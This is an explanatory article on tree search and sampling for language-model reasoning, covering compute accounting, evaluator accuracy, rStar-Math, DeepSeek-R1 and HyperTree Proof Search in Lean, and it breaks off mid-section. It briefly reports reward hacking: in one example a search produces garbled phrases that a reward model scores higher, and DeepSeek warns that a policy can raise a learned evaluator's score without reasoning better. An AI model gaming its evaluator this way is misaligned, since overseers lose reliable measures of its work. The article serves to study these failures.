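### Whose reward does the search raise?

One of Feng and colleagues' tasks has no right answers. The policy, a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2, replies to ordinary requests, and a reward model scores the replies. The reward model comes from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and learned from people's preferences between answers. Feng and colleagues measured computation on this task in forward passes, which are single runs of the network that normally produce one token each.

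Tree search with MCTS-α reached high rewards with far fewer passes than sampling. Without search, replies averaged a reward of 0.32 and took 58 passes, while MCTS-α reached 2.22 with 186 passes. The best of ten samples reached about 1.5 with 580 passes, and the best of 50 reached at most 2.41 with 2,900 passes.

But the same reward model supplied the training labels for TS-LLM's value model and ORM and then graded the results. The experiment therefore shows that search efficiently raises that model's score, but not that people would prefer the replies. The word problems have an answer key that is independent of the evaluator, while this experiment has no independent check.

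In one published example, a user asked which careers they would be good at. The policy without search gave a vague but mostly readable reply, which the reward model scored at −2.63. A search that greedily followed the value model produced worse text, a string of phrases such as "healthcare policy policy advocacy consulting public diplomacy", but it got a higher reward of −2.03.

### What counts as equal cost?

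Whether two methods use equal compute depends on whether one counts the tokens the evaluator processes. Suppose best-of-16 and beam search with K = 16 both generate solutions of ten steps, with 50 tokens per step. In best-of-16, the evaluator processes each finished solution once. In beam search, it scores 16 partial solutions after every step. If it reprocesses each one from the beginning, it processes 44,000 tokens in total, compared with 8,000 for best-of-16.

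The prices below come from *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026), which uses $0.03 per million tokens read and $0.10 per million written for an open model with 20 billion parameters. For simplicity, the example leaves out the cost of the tokens the policy reads.

| Measure | Best-of-16 | Beam search, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished solutions | 16 | 16 |
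| Tokens the policy writes | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens written or read by either model | 16,000 | 52,000 |
| Price | 0.10 cents | 0.21 cents |
| Rounds of scoring, one after another | 1 | 10 |

The fair comparison for this beam search is best-of-16 at equal numbers of solutions or generated tokens, best-of-32 at equal price, and best-of-52 at equal processing. If beam search beats best-of-16 but loses to best-of-32, the ranking depends on which unit is used to match the methods. An evaluator that stored its work between steps would read only 8,000 tokens here, which would remove the price gap, but the search would still take ten rounds.

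Wei and colleagues propose that researchers report all the parts of the cost. Their estimate of the computation for one problem is

2 × P(policy) × T(policy) + 2 × P(evaluator) × T(evaluator) + C(verify)

where P is a model's number of parameters, T is the number of tokens it processes, and C(verify) is the cost of any exact check, such as running a program. The formula makes it obvious when a large evaluator costs more than the small policy it guides.

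On TS-LLM's logic puzzles, MCTS-α used 190 tokens per problem and ten samples used about 800, yet the search took slightly longer, at 0.47 seconds against 0.44. When TS-LLM searched over tokens, the policy took 0.067 seconds to expand a node, and the separate value model took 2.02 seconds to score the new options. A shared network and stored results cut the scoring time to 0.074 seconds. The forward-pass counts seem to leave out the scoring work, since a greedy search guided by the value model took 62 passes per reply, barely more than the 58 without search.

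Sampling also has an advantage in waiting time because a computer can generate many independent samples at once, while beam search has to score one step before it starts the next, as *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) explains. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two methods that don't use a tree and found that their ranking reversed when efficiency was measured in time instead of tokens. One long chain of reasoning was more token-efficient than a majority vote over shorter ones, but the vote reached the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast.

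### The best method depends on the problem and the budget

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran the most influential comparison of search with sampling. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 problems from the MATH data set, using a PRM trained on rollouts from the same model. They measured compute in generations, where one generation is one sampled solution. Beam search with K partial solutions counts as K generations, the same as best-of-K, so the measure leaves out the compute used to run the PRM. Lookahead by k steps uses K × (k + 1) generations, because the policy writes k extra steps for every step it may keep. A budget of 256 generations with three steps of lookahead therefore allows only 64 partial solutions.

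Beam search did much better than best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse. Lookahead generally did worst at equal budgets because its better estimates didn't make up for generating fewer solutions.

The averages don't show how strongly the results depend on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues had the model attempt every problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five equal groups by success rate. Beam search got worse as its budget grew in the two easiest groups, but it consistently beat best-of-N in the next two. No method made much progress in the hardest group.

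This pattern makes sense because most samples are already right on easy problems, so search has little to add, and strong selection can favour features that the PRM wrongly rewards. On harder problems, the policy rarely gets every step right by itself, so guidance after each step helps. If the policy almost never proposes a useful step, the evaluator has almost nothing useful to select.

Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-64 with only 16 generations, a reduction of up to a factor of four. But this requires knowing the difficulty first. Snell and colleagues estimated it from 2,048 samples per problem, even when they used the PRM's average score instead of the answer key, and they didn't count the compute for those samples. A practical system would need an estimate that takes far less compute, or classifying the problem would use much more than it could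 save.

They also tested a third use of the budget, a model trained to revise its previous answers one after another. Easy problems benefited most from using the whole budget on revisions, and harder ones from a mix of revisions and fresh samples. The revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so an evaluator or a vote still had to choose among the versions.

### How accurate does the evaluator have to be?

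Snell and colleagues used one PRM, whereas Chen, White and colleagues (2024) varied the evaluator's accuracy directly in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*. The policy, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short programs to solve word problems. The simulated evaluator based its scores on the correct result but reversed them in a set share of cases. They compared best-of-five with an MCTS that completed each partial program and gave each step the highest score among its completions.

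Tree search did consistently worse than best-of-five when the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or less. At 90%, its results improved sharply and it began to outperform best-of-five. With a perfect evaluator, tree search solved 76.2% of the questions in Spider, a set of database queries, compared with 71.0% for best-of-five.

Search needs such accuracy because it relies on the evaluator repeatedly, while best-of-five makes one choice at the end. A search that kept a single branch and made five choices in a row, each with an 80% chance of being right, would get all five right only 33% of the time. With a 90% chance per choice, the figure is 59%. A search that keeps several branches can still succeed after some mistakes, but Chen and colleagues found that theirs tended to commit to a wrong partial program once that program had a high score.

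The real evaluators of the time mostly fell short. Given a correct and an incorrect query from Spider, CodeLlama-13B scored the correct one higher only 58% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo did so 77% of the time, though GPT-4-Turbo reached 94% on the word problems. In half of the misjudged pairs that the researchers inspected from Bird, a harder set of queries, the higher-scoring query would not run. Training the evaluator and giving it the results of each query raised its accuracy on Spider to 88.5%.

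Even then, best-of-five solved 70.3% of the Spider questions and tree search solved 67.5%. On Bird, tree search took 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for best-of-five, and solved slightly fewer questions. Of the 28 Spider questions that only best-of-five solved, tree search missed 17 because of the evaluator's mistakes and 11 because it stopped before finding a correct query.

The 90% threshold comes from one fairly weak policy with five candidates per choice, so it is not a constant. A harder question is whether one can buy the missing accuracy by calling the evaluator more often. Buvanesh and colleagues studied this by splitting an evaluator's ranking errors into two parts. If p is the chance that a wrong solution scores at least as high as a correct one, then

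p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, which measures consistent error, and the second is the variance, which measures inconsistency. Suppose an evaluator misranks one pair of solutions 30% of the time and another pair 70% of the time. Averaging many scores nearly eliminates the first error but makes the second nearly certain. In the experiments, more evaluation steadily reduced the variance while the bias levelled off. The researchers estimate that at large budgets bias makes up 91–99% of the remaining error. With 128 solutions per problem, selection stopped an average of 14.3 percentage points short of coverage.

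### Newer comparisons

Later work with stronger models has not shown that either tree search or plain sampling is better in general. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), none of the several tree searches tested beat best-of-N, although they generated considerably more tokens. The PRM's estimates became less reliable as the reasoning got longer, which may be why the best tree search was an MCTS that used only the scores of finished solutions.

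*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) found that best-of-N and step-level beam search performed almost equally at N = 64. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, best-of-N solved 65.8% of 500 MATH problems and beam search solved 66.4%. A modified search that adds a penalty to the PRM's scores reached 70.2%, so step scores may be more useful when the search doesn't trust them fully.

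MCTS can be especially wasteful. In the experiments of *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, it solved 37.4% of the MATH problems using 59,000 tokens per problem, while a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores solved 37.2% using 2,440. This was partly because of repeated paraphrases and partly because the evaluator was noisy. It gave very different scores to correct solutions of the same problem, so the search kept switching branches and left many unfinished. Merging paraphrases and averaging several evaluators raised MCTS to 40.0% and reduced its token use to 22,900. The vote was not run with that many tokens, so we can't tell from these results which method is better when both use the same number.

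Plain sampling has also improved, because the methods for evaluating samples have improved. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each one repeatedly. On 15 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, this solved 8, compared with 4 for a majority vote and 1 for a single attempt. On one problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one was right. The checks gave the correct solution a score of 98% and the most common wrong answer 36%. The method uses no tree, but with 50 checks per solution, one problem takes 10,000 calls to the evaluator, so counting only the samples understates the computation.

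In November 2026, Buvanesh and colleagues compared three search methods, including evaluator calls in the total price. Their own method starts with up to 128 solutions, pauses every 2,048 tokens and drops the lowest-scoring quarter. The language model scores its own partial solutions in random groups of four, and repeats this three times. Of the other two methods, one used a trained PRM, and the other, DeepConf, judged partial solutions by how confident the model's token probabilities were. DeepConf's scoring adds almost nothing to the price, so the researchers let it start with twice as many solutions. On contest mathematics, which the model already did well, the new method and DeepConf reached similar peak accuracy. On programming problems, the new method beat the better of the other two by 10 percentage points. All three methods drop partial solutions, so the comparison tests how to score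 them, not whether search beats plain sampling. Accuracy still fell short of coverage, as it does when selecting among finished solutions.

Search has a clearer advantage when its feedback is reliable and the policy can learn from it. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ideas for training a small language model and a program ran them. The search proposed 80 ideas per round and used the results of earlier rounds to guide later ones. Best-of-N got the same number of ideas, up to 240, but proposed them all independently. The two started at about the same level, and the search was ahead from the second round on. Each node here is a complete idea with a measured result, so the search does not have to estimate the value of unfinished work, and new proposals can build on earlier experiments.

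## Can what the search finds be trained back into the model?

A tree search can find a better solution than the language model would have written by itself, but the model stays the same, so the next problem takes just as much searching. AlphaZero got more out of each search by training its policy to imitate the result. Wei and colleagues describe the same double use of search with language models: it improves the answer to one problem, and it produces training data that can improve the model permanently. The usual loop has five steps:

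1. Run a tree search on many problems with known answers, using the current policy and evaluator.
2. Compare the final answers with the answer key and keep the correct solutions.
3. Train the policy to write these solutions.
4. Train the evaluator on both correct and incorrect branches of the trees.
5. Repeat with the new policy and the new evaluator.

The policy learns less from each search than AlphaZero's policy did. AlphaZero's policy learned from every position, even in lost games, but the policy in this loop normally learns only from complete solutions with the right answer. It learns nothing from a problem that the search never solves, and step 2 lets through faulty solutions that happen to reach the right answer.

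### Four rounds of rStar-Math

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research Asia, ran the loop four times on 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The final policy and evaluator had 7 billion parameters each.

Each reasoning step in their trees is a piece of Python code, with the reasoning in words as a comment. A program runs the new code together with the code of all earlier steps and drops the step if the code fails. Guan and colleagues call the resulting solutions "step-by-step verified", but code can run without an error and still be wrong. In the example of 10 − (x − 3) = 6, a program could solve the incorrectly expanded equation 10 − x − 3 = 6 without an error and return x = 1.

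The search chooses among steps with an older rule than AlphaZero's:

score = Q + c × √(ln(visits to parent) / visits to step)

This formula has no prior, so the policy affects the search only through the steps it proposes, normally eight at each point. When a rollout reaches a final answer, every step on its path gains 1 point if the answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. A step's Q is its average points per rollout, so a step whose rollouts reached six right answers and two wrong ones has Q = (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. For each problem, the policy then trains on the two correct solutions whose steps have the highest average Q.

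With only 16 rollouts per problem, Q is too noisy to say whether a step deserves 0.5 or 0.6, but it can usually tell a good step from a bad one. Guan and colleagues therefore trained their evaluator on comparisons. From the steps that follow the same partial solution, they took the two with the highest Q that led to a right answer and the two with the lowest Q that led to a wrong one. For each pair, the evaluator's scores r give a loss of

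−log σ(r(good) − r(bad)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the good step scores 0.6 and the bad one −0.4, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, it is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the evaluator doesn't have to reproduce the noisy Q values. In the final tests, this evaluator reached 89.4% on MATH, compared with 88.2% for one trained directly on the Q values.

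The four rounds differed in who did the searching and how much:

- In round 1, the small model was too weak to start the loop, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters, wrote the solutions.
- In round 2, the newly trained 7-billion-parameter policy took over and did enough rollouts to train the first reliable evaluator.
- In round 3, that evaluator began to guide the search by giving each new step a starting score. The answer key still scored the finished solutions.
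- In round 4, the search made up to 128 rollouts on problems it had not yet solved.

| Round | Training problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | MATH, policy alone | MATH, with search | AIME 2024, policy alone | AIME 2024, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 58.8% | – | 0.0% | – |
| 1 | 60.2% | 21.0% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 56.0% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
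| 3 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, and the 2024 set has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. The researchers stopped the loop after round 4 because 19 of the 20 unsolved training problems they checked had wrong answers in the key.

These scores were remarkable for a model of this size in early 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview, released a few months earlier, scored 85.5% on MATH. The final policy also beat the much larger model that started the loop, which scored 75.3%.

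The table shows how much of the benefit of search the policy learned. Training raised the policy's own accuracy on MATH by almost 20 points, and searching with the final models added another 11. On AIME, search nearly doubled the score even after four rounds of training. The policy also got slightly worse at grade-school problems, falling from 91.6% to 89.7%.

Most of the improvement with search after round 1 came from the evaluator. When Guan and colleagues kept the policy from round 1 and replaced only the evaluator, accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Replacing the policy as well added 2.4 points.

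rStar-Math also compares its system with best-of-N at equal numbers of solutions. Best-of-N, using a Qwen model of the same size and an ORM ten times as large as rStar-Math's evaluator, reached 88.4% on MATH and 26.7% on AIME. The search scored slightly higher on MATH and much higher on AIME. But it sampled 32 candidates for every step and generated an average of 15,700 tokens per completed AIME solution, so comparing equal numbers of solutions favors the search.

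### Does the training data need a tree?

Rejection sampling runs the same loop without a tree. It samples complete solutions independently, keeps the correct ones and trains the model on them. If it worked just as well, the extra computation for tree search would be unnecessary.

Guan and colleagues trained the same starting model once on solutions found by search and once on solutions from rejection sampling, with two correct solutions per problem. Without searching, the model solved 78.4% of MATH after training on the search data and 73.4% after training on the rejection-sampling data. Training on GPT-4 solutions from a public data set gave 69.6%. However, rejection sampling had 32 attempts at each problem, while the search in round 4 had up to 128 rollouts on the hardest problems and chose among up to 16 candidates at every step. Some of the five-point lead may therefore come from more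 computation.

The lead was much smaller in earlier experiments, in which Feng and colleagues retrained the TS-LLM models once on grade-school word problems. The policy's accuracy without search rose from 41.4% to 47.9%, compared with 47.5% for rejection sampling with 100 samples per problem. Retraining also improved accuracy with search. MCTS-α's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.2% with a new evaluator, 54.1% with a new policy, and 56.5% with both.

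Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, ran two rounds with three different language models. Their evaluator measures progress as well as correctness. A solution's value v starts at 0, and each step changes it by

(1 − v)/(m + 1) × (1 − 2r)

where m is the number of steps still needed, and r is 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one. In a correct solution of four steps, v rises to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and finally 1. If the second step is wrong, three steps are still needed, and v falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. As with Math-Shepherd's hard labels, a step counts as correct if any branch beneath it reaches the right answer.

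The retrained evaluator was clearly useful. A search with it reached 48.5% on MATH, against 42.5% for a majority vote that used as many tokens. Gains in the policies were less convincing. LLaMA-3-8B rose from 20.8% to 34.3% on MATH, but a version trained on sampled solutions reached 33.5%, and the original model scored 30.0% when its prompt included worked examples. A Mistral model rose from 29.3% to 31.1% in the first round, then dropped to 24.4% in the second. The third model also ended slightly below its starting point. All three improved on average across MATH and two other tests, but one of the other two was GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gets 25% and none of the models got above 32%.

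### DeepSeek's failed attempts

In the same month as *rStar-Math*, DeepSeek described two attempts with PRMs and MCTS that it had abandoned. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reasons but no scores.

DeepSeek had three objections to process reward models (PRMs). First, in general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. Second, reliable step labels are hard to get in large numbers. Third, training a policy against a learned evaluator leads to reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises without its reasoning improving. Retraining the evaluator to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek did find PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but their benefits in training were too small to justify the extra computation.

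The MCTS attempt closely followed AlphaZero. DeepSeek prompted its model to tag the steps of its reasoning, searched for answers with a value model, trained both models on the results and repeated the process. The loop stalled because limiting the enormous number of possible branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model, which guided every step, was also not good enough to keep the results improving.

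What worked instead was reinforcement learning on final answers, which compares each of the model's 16 solutions to a question with the group's average. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of the model, the reward had one part for a right answer and another for following the required format. Each solution's advantage is

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

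If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, ignoring the format reward. Training then makes every token of the right solutions more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. This needs no tree, step labels or learned evaluator. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 solutions each, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The solutions also became much longer, because the model began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how. In one example from the middle of training, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

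### Why did one loop work and the other stall?

The size of the models explains part of the difference. In round 1 of rStar-Math, generating data with the 236-billion-parameter model took two weeks on 80 H100 GPUs, with only eight rollouts per problem. Generating data with the 7-billion-parameter model took three days on 60 older GPUs, with 16 rollouts per problem. DeepSeek was training a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Its solutions were also far longer. An rStar-Math tree was at most 16 steps deep, while DeepSeek eventually allowed 65,536 tokens per solution.

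Reinforcement learning, by contrast, seems to work better on large models. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their solutions got longer and made no real progress on AIME. But a later run raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had trained by conventional methods.

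The design of rStar-Math also avoided several of DeepSeek's objections. Code has clear boundaries between steps. The evaluator only had to rank steps, and the answer key scored every finished solution during training. Most importantly, the policy imitated correct solutions and was never rewarded for a high evaluator score, so it had little chance to learn to exploit the evaluator's errors. But the method works only for problems that have a known answer and can be broken into short pieces of code. Guan and colleagues suggest extending it to other kinds of reasoning by using human labels or checks by a second model, which would bring back the problem of unreliable labels.

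It is also harder for a value model to predict the outcome when the policy can correct itself. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that later parts of a long solution may revise or contradict its beginning, so the beginning is little help in predicting how it will end. If a model makes the false bracket step but usually corrects it ten lines later, the step hardly lowers its chance of success, and a value model has almost no drop to detect.

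One of DeepSeek's experiments fits this explanation. DeepSeek compared its method with PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning that uses a value model. A setting called λ controls how much PPO relies on the value model's estimates for unfinished text. PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's method on MATH when λ was 0.95, a common setting, but nearly caught up when λ was 1, where the final reward replaces those estimates.

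Self-correction may also make an external tree less necessary, because the model does some of the searching within a single chain of text. The model can learn from a failed attempt because it remains in the text, whereas the policy in a tree search sees only the steps leading to the current branch and not the mistakes in neighbouring ones. However, no separate evaluator decides when to turn back, and DeepSeek found that its model sometimes stays on a wrong path. Independent samples therefore still help, and a majority vote raised the finished DeepSeek-R1 from 79.8% to 86.7% on AIME 2024.

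Sampling alone did not make up for a lack of self-correction. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, improved from 9.3% to 13.4% on the same test with a vote over 64 samples. GPT-4o differs from DeepSeek-R1 in many other ways, but DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model as DeepSeek-R1, also scored only 39.2%.

Models trained on search data can also backtrack. In one rStar-Math example, the policy spends three steps setting up an equation that would lead to a wrong answer, then drops it and solves the problem in a simpler way. None of the training data was designed to teach this. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning can teach a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to search a hidden tree. To succeed, the transformer has to learn when to explore, how to avoid repeating itself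 and when to backtrack.

Training a model to imitate better solutions can still work. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1 instead of a tree search. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters then solved 92.8% of MATH and 55.5% of AIME 2024 in a single attempt. The rStar-Math model of the same size had reached 90.0% and 53.3% by choosing from 64 searched solutions. The Qwen model had a far stronger teacher, whereas rStar-Math made its own data after the first round. Imitation also beat direct reinforcement learning for a 32-billion-parameter model, which solved 72.6% of AIME with imitation and 47.0% with reinforcement learning.

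### Trees inside reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's method gives every token in a solution the same credit, so if a solution is sound until its last line, training discourages the good steps along with the bad one. A tree makes it possible to credit each step separately. Suppose eight solutions share their first step and then split into two groups of four, which continue with step A or step B. Three succeed after A and one after B. The success rate before the split was 50%, so A raised it by 25 points and B lowered it by 25. These are rollout labels like Math-Shepherd's, but they come from the current policy, so no separate evaluator has to be retrained as the policy changes.

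*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes three systems that use tree search inside reinforcement learning. All three branch at tokens where the model is uncertain, because that is where solutions diverge. TreeRL takes its step rewards from the tree and needs no PRM. TreePO also stores the computation for shared beginnings, which cuts the compute needed to generate solutions by up to 43%. BFS-PO builds each new branch on the shortest correct solution found so far, which trains the model to write shorter solutions. The survey calls search inside reinforcement learning "a largely open research area", with only a few published attempts.

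*DeepSearch* (2025) runs MCTS inside the training loop. It aims to address the diminishing returns of ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which gains less and less after thousands of steps, even with more computation. DeepSearch compares promising points across the whole tree to decide where to search next, and it stores the solutions it finds to avoid searching for them again. It averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests, a record for its class of models at the time, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than methods that simply trained for longer.

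## What changes when a proof checker judges the result?

Training for rStar-Math and DeepSeek-R1 relied on answer keys, which check only the final answer. A proof checker tests every step, so it rejects lucky guesses and solutions in which two mistakes cancel out.

A checker also closes the gap that Brown and colleagues found between generating a correct solution and selecting it. A program that searches for formal proofs can check every candidate, so one correct proof among thousands is enough, and the share of problems solved equals the coverage. Writing a correct proof is the hard part, and the search still needs a learned evaluator to choose which unfinished proofs to continue.

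### A small proof in Lean

In the formal language Lean, a goal is a statement that still needs a proof, along with a list of assumptions the proof may use. A tactic is a single proof move that either proves a goal or replaces it with new goals, called subgoals. The rules guarantee that proving all the subgoals would prove the original goal. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of proving that, for natural numbers, if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k for every k. The proof uses induction on k, first proving the statement for k = 0 and then proving that if it holds for some k, it also holds for k + 1.

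| Step | Goal | Tactic | What remains of this goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + k ≤ m + k | `induction k` | Two subgoals: n + 0 ≤ m + 0, and n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 with the new assumption n + k ≤ m + k |
| 2 | n + 0 ≤ m + 0 | `exact`, with the assumption n ≤ m | Nothing |
| 3 | n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 | `rw` (rewrite), with a library theorem that a + 1 ≤ b + 1 exactly when a ≤ b | n + k ≤ m + k |
| 4 | n + k ≤ m + k | `exact`, with the new assumption from step 1 | Nothing |

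Lean rejects a tactic that breaks the rules, such as trying to finish step 4 with the assumption n ≤ m. But a tactic can obey the rules and still be a bad move. For example, to prove n + k ≤ m + k, one could use the rule that A ≤ B and B ≤ C together imply A ≤ C, with B = 0. That leaves the subgoals n + k ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ m + k. Lean accepts the move because these two subgoals together imply the original goal, but the first is false unless n and k are both 0.

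Lean checks only that a step is correct, not that it is useful, so it can accept a step that leaves an unprovable subgoal. Lample and colleagues note that such dead ends are frequent in theorem proving. One unprovable subgoal ruins every proof that depends on it, whereas a weak move in chess or Go does not necessarily lose the game.

Tactics are programs that sometimes construct faulty proofs, so Lean has a small core, the kernel, that checks the logic of whatever they produce. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which lets a person or program write an outline first and fill the gaps later, but a finished proof must not depend on `sorry`. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, counts a solution as correct if and only if the kernel accepts it without `sorry` or other forbidden assumptions.

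### Trees with AND and OR

*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines the structure of goals and tactics as an AND/OR graph. A goal is an OR node, which is solved if any tactic for it works. A tactic is an AND node, which works only if all the subgoals it leaves are solved. A finished proof contains exactly one tactic for each of its goals, along with proofs of all the subgoals those tactics leave. In the proof above, `induction k` leaves two subgoals, and each of the other tactics leaves one or none.

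Proving a theorem is similar in structure to playing a game, where a winning plan needs one good move at each turn and an answer to every reply. But AlphaZero can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies, while a prover has to prove every subgoal, even one that looks unimportant.

A proof must establish every subgoal, so a search should value a tactic by the chance of proving all the subgoals it leaves. Suppose tactic A leaves two subgoals with chances of success of 0.9 and 0.2, while tactic B leaves one with a chance of 0.4. If A's subgoals are independent, the chance of proving both is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so B is the better move. Averaging the values for A would give 0.55 and lead the search to choose A instead.

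Multiplying the subgoals' chances of being proved can also be too pessimistic. If two subgoals each have a 0.5 chance and both depend on the same difficult fact, the search will probably prove both or neither. The chance of proving both is then close to 0.5, while the product is 0.25. Lample and colleagues multiply anyway and say they assume independence for simplicity.

LEVER, a search algorithm from Columbia University, works with costs instead of probabilities. The cost can be the money spent on the language model, the length of the proof, or a weighted sum of several such measures. The rules are

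V(alternative) = sum of V over all its subgoals

V(goal) = minimum over alternatives of (cost of producing the alternative + V(alternative))

If A costs 2 cents to produce and its subgoals are expected to cost 3 and 60 cents, its total is 65 cents. If B costs 2 cents and its subgoal is expected to cost 30, its total is 32 cents. The lower total, 32 cents, becomes the value of the goal. Adding costs and multiplying probabilities are closely related, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

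The costs of unproved goals are estimates. A language model reads the goal and picks one of seven cost ranges, and the search corrects this prediction as it gains experience. After k attempts with costs v₁ to vₖ, the estimate for a fresh attempt is

exp[(n log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log vₖ) / (n + k)]

where V₀ is the prediction and n is the number of attempts it counts for. If the prediction was 10 cents, the first attempt cost 40, and n is 1, the new estimate is 20 cents. When a fresh attempt looks clearly cheaper than the best existing one, LEVER asks the language model for another way to break down the same goal. This avoids a weakness of TS-LLM, whose trees kept the candidates they had drawn at the start.

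### HyperTree Proof Search

In 2022, Lample and colleagues at Meta and several universities published HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS), an algorithm that adapts AlphaZero's search to AND/OR structures, along with a detailed account of its training. A hypertree is a tree in which one branch can lead to several nodes at once, as a tactic can produce several subgoals.

HTPS has a policy and a critic, which is the paper's word for a value model. They share one network, which has 600 million parameters in the versions for Lean and Metamath, an older and simpler proof language. As the policy, the network reads a goal and writes tactics. As the critic, it reads a goal and chooses between two words, one for provable and one for unprovable, and the probability of the first is the goal's value. The search repeats three steps:

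1. Selection. At the main goal, the search picks a tactic, using PUCT in the Lean and Metamath experiments. It then goes down into all the subgoals of that tactic, picks a tactic for each, and continues until every branch ends in a goal that is already solved or one that the policy has not yet worked on. AlphaZero's selection follows a single path, while this one marks out a whole partial proof.
2. Expansion. For each unexplored goal at the end of a branch, the policy samples several tactics and the proof system runs them. The search discards tactics that fail. If several tactics lead to the same subgoals, it keeps only one, such as the fastest in Lean.
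3. Backup. A solved goal gets the value 1. A goal for which every sampled tactic failed gets 0, and the critic estimates the rest. The search multiplies the values of subgoals on the way up, then adds the result to the running total of each tactic it used. A tactic's Q is its total divided by its visits.

In a numerical example from Lample and colleagues, a tactic at the main goal leaves two subgoals. The search reduces the first to two further goals, one just proved (value 1) and one that looks hard (value 0.1), so the first subgoal gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The second subgoal depends on one goal with a value of 0.4, so the whole partial proof scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. This round raises the tactic's visit count from one to two and its total value from 0.5 to 0.54, so its Q falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Another tactic at the main goal has a Q of 0.3, so the low value of one hard goal deep in the tree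 shifts the search's preference toward that other tactic.

HTPS also differs from AlphaZero in some smaller ways. Untried tactics start with a Q of 0.5 instead of 0, so the search does not treat them as certain failures. The search also removes any tactic that would make the proof loop, for example by rewriting a + b as b + a and back again.

An earlier prover, Holophrasm, treated theorem proving as a two-player game in which one player chooses tactics and the other picks the hardest subgoal. Lample and colleagues argue that this can overlook a subgoal that seems easy but is impossible to prove. They could follow all the subgoals because most tactics leave only one or two.

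### Learning from its own proofs

HTPS could not start from random weights as AlphaZero did, because such a network would almost never write a valid tactic. Its network first learned from mathematics papers and then from human-written proofs, including proofs of 24,000 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library. In the online training that followed, many copies of the prover searched for proofs at the same time, other machines trained the network on the results, and the provers received the updated network every five minutes.

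The critic's training target was 1 for solved goals and 0 for goals on which every tactic had failed. For other goals that the search had visited often, the target was the Q-value of the best tactic. On a set of 160 mathematical identities, HTPS eventually proved 78.1% with these targets, but only 63.1% when every unsolved goal had a target of 0, which was worse than using no critic (65.6%). A failed search does not show that a goal is unprovable, so a critic trained with a target of 0 for every unsolved goal gives estimates that are far too low.

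Lample and colleagues tried training the policy with a method close to AlphaZero's, using the tactics the search had favoured at every well-visited goal. Training only on finished proofs worked better, and using just the shortest or fastest proof of each theorem worked better still. With eight searches per theorem, training on the shortest proofs led to 68.6% of the Metamath theorems available during training being proved, compared with 51.6% for the AlphaZero-like method. The gap was smaller on unseen theorems, at 57.4% to 54.4%. One likely reason the AlphaZero-like method did worse is that a search can visit a goal many times without ever proving it, and the tactics it tried there are poor examples.

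The main experiments measured how many theorems the system proved in Metamath and Lean, with and without online training. Metamath's only rule is substitution, so even 2 + 2 = 4 takes several steps. The Lean problems came from miniF2F, a set of high-school-level competition problems. The system used tree search for the results in both columns below.

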